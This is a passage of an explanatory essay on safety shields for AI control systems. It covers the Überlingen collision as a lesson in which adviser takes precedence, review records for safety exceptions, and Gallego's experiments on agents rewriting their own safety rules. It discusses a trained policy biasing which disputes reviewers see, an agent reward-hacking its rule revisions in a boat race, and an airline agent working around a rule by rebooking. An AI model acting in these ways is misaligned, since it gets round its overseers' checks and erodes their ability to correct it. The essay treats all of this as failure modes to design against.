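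Suppose the limit is 5%, and a car on a motorway has an 8% risk if it drives on and a 12% risk if it makes an emergency stop. Both actions exceed the limit, so a shield that blocked every such action would permit nothing. In this situation, Rieder and colleagues' shield permits only the safest action, which here is to drive on. If the critic also rated driving on higher, the formal model would have to allow it despite the limit. A policy of "refuse when in doubt" is therefore incomplete. The designers also need to specify a fallback for each kind of situation and account for its risk.

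They also need to decide beforehand which adviser prevails, because a disagreement between two competent advisers can be worse than following either one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled the visual warning that would have alerted him. He noticed the danger about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend.

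Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have separated. They would probably also have separated if the Tupolev had descended and the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A similar conflict had almost caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier. The German investigators' 2004 report found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crews had no clear rule for whether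 to obey TCAS or the controller.

The International Civil Aviation Organization then made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS manoeuvre even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that affect its path until the conflict is over. The rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because TCAS coordinates its advice between the two aircraft and updates it every second or so, whereas a controller's order takes several seconds to say and may rest on older radar data.

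Überlingen counts against letting a person overrule an automatic system in the last few seconds, when that person can't see what the system has told others to do. It is no evidence that proofs should outrank critics, because TCAS isn't a proved formal model. The later version of TCAS is better at reversing its advice when one aircraft fails to comply, which helps when somebody breaks the precedence rule.

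### A review record

A reviewer who later wants to know why a system did something forbidden needs more than "approved". Here is a possible record for the car at 35 metres, with invented test results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Disputed state | 20 m/s, stationary obstacle 35 m ahead, no room to steer |
| Versions | Critic 14, formal model 6, specification 3 |
| Witness | Full braking at 4 m/s²; the car hits the obstacle at 11 m/s |
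| Deciding assumption | Guaranteed braking; the verdict changes at 5.7 m/s² |
| Test results | 3,000 grip measurements at random points on a closed test track in dry weather, none below 6.5 m/s² |
| Verdict | Prohibition stands on public roads; exception on the test track |
| Scope | This track, dry surface, up to 20 m/s, current tyres |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once after rain, frost, or a change of tyres or brakes |
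| Approval | The person responsible for the specification, who doesn't work on the policy |

The exception is limited to the assumption that decides the dispute. The measurements are of grip, so they support changing only the braking figure, and only on this track. At 6.5 m/s² the car needs 31 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 4 metres. If its brakes respond a quarter of a second late, the car travels another 5 metres and the exception is no longer justified. The reviewer should therefore insist on a measurement of the delay before signing.

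When an exception expires should depend on the evidence behind it. An exception based on a new proof that uses a measured grip can remain in force after engineers retrain the policy, because the proof covers any policy that the shield controls. An exception based on rollouts of one policy should end when engineers retrain that policy.

Explanations of a shield's decisions can help a reviewer fill in the witness. A shield is usually a huge table of states and permitted actions, which gives no reasons. Rieder and colleagues summarise it with small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3, an object is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The explanation comes in three levels:

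1. The state is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. Only braking is permitted because the distance is less than 5 metres. Above that, keeping the current speed would also be allowed.
3. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 next. From there, even braking leads to a collision within two steps.

The third level is a witness, and the reviewer can use the second to see which measurement to check. The trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, but they explain only the model's calculation, and a wrong braking figure would produce an equally clear explanation. That clarity could even make a tired reviewer less likely to question the figure.

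### Who chooses the cases?

The trained policy should not choose which disputes get reviewed. Suppose reviewers approve every safe case and wrongly approve a tenth of the unsafe ones. If they see 500 disputes drawn at random from routine operation, about 18 are unsafe and they approve about two of those, so 0.4% of the exceptions they grant are unsafe. Now suppose the policy picks the 500, and 64% of them are unsafe, as in the example of the optimised policy. With the same error rates, the reviewers approve 32 unsafe cases and 180 safe ones, so 15% of the exceptions are unsafe.

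This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training already steers the policy towards states that the critic overrates. If engineers then rewrite the rule to fit the approved cases, the critic's errors become part of the rule.

Selection can also distort the evidence in the opposite way, by supplying only cases that look good. For example, the policy might request a review only on dry roads.

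Even a fair sample of disputes is one-sided, because the formal model is stricter than the value estimate in every dispute. A review can therefore relax the rule or leave it alone, but it will rarely find a reason to tighten it. Errors then accumulate. If each exception independently has a 2% chance of being a mistake, fifty exceptions have a 64% chance of including at least one mistake. Random checks of states that both the value estimate and the formal model accepted can reveal reasons to tighten the rule, and old exceptions should expire unless someone renews them.

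Software outside the policy's control should log every dispute and draw the sample. An agent can still flag a refusal as wrong, and the reasons it gives may be useful, but those cases should be kept separate and not count towards the estimated false-alarm rate. Cases flagged by a product team whose bonus depends on completed tasks should be treated the same way.

### Agents that write their own safety rules

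Some researchers want agents to learn safety rules from experience. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) tested a language model that repeatedly attempts a task, receives a warning after each dangerous step, and then rewrites its own instructions. The warning doesn't indicate what was dangerous or why, and the model keeps only the rewritten instructions from one round to the next.

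In one task, a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing it straight ahead traps it permanently in a corner, which earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on a hidden score that includes safety. A short detour earns 43 on both. After three rounds of three attempts with warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically took the detour, and it correctly identified the direction of pushing as the hazard in the rules it wrote for itself. Without the warnings, it kept pushing the box into the corner and wrote the rule "Never move away from the goal's direction."

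Rewriting rules from reward alone could make a safe agent unsafe. In a boat race, the model went round the track the right way by default and scored 20 on the hidden measure. After revising its instructions to get more reward, it typically went the wrong way and scored −10. This strongly supports keeping the critic's reward out of rule revision, although each condition had only three runs.

The danger warnings worked well partly because they came from the true hidden score. When Gallego added false warnings to half of the harmless steps, the average hidden score fell by 15%, but the effect varied widely. In a task where the agent should behave the same with or without a supervisor, false warnings on a fifth of the harmless steps cut the score by 59%. In the boat race, a false-warning rate of 5% did more damage than higher rates.

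Those experiments covered only false alarms, but the worry in a disputed state is a missed alarm. Gallego suggests that a probe of a reward model could supply the warnings in practice. If the probe missed the same dangers as the critic, the agent would write clear, confident rules that permit them. Each new version also replaces the old one, so an agent could drop a good rule because no warning had come up recently.

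The instructions are at least easy to read, which makes them useful as proposals. An engineer could compare a proposed rule with the formal model, look for a counterexample, and adopt the rule if none is found. A rule that only adds a prohibition needs less scrutiny than one that lifts a prohibition, provided the extra refusals are safe.

The safer way to let a system relax its own limits is to prove beforehand which relaxations are allowed. Fulton and Platzer's agent may discard a candidate model only when an observation contradicts it, and the shields of Feng and colleagues loosen only as measurements narrow the possible values of a quantity the proof already covers. The car could use a wider range of actions after testing its brakes, but it couldn't decide that collisions matter less. People set the specification and the permitted updates, and the agent supplies measurements. This is less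 flexible than Gallego's method, because a person must still handle any hazard or exception that nobody included in the proof.

Microsoft took a similar position on authority in a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding aim is for humans to keep meaningful control, and that models must not try to evade oversight. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the code takes priority over users' preferences and particular tasks. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

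Under that principle, an airline agent that encounters the faulty basic-economy rule would tell the passenger that it can't change the cabin and pass the request to staff. It wouldn't cancel the booking and make a new one to get the same result. The passenger loses some time, but the airline learns that the rule is wrong, which it wouldn't if the agent had worked around it without telling anyone. Failing is harder to define for an agent halfway through a database migration, where the designers would have to specify a safe place to stop.

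The draft was out for consultation, and Microsoft was not yet using it in training. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027. A model trained to follow such a code might still not follow it, so an operator would still need a gate that the model can't edit.
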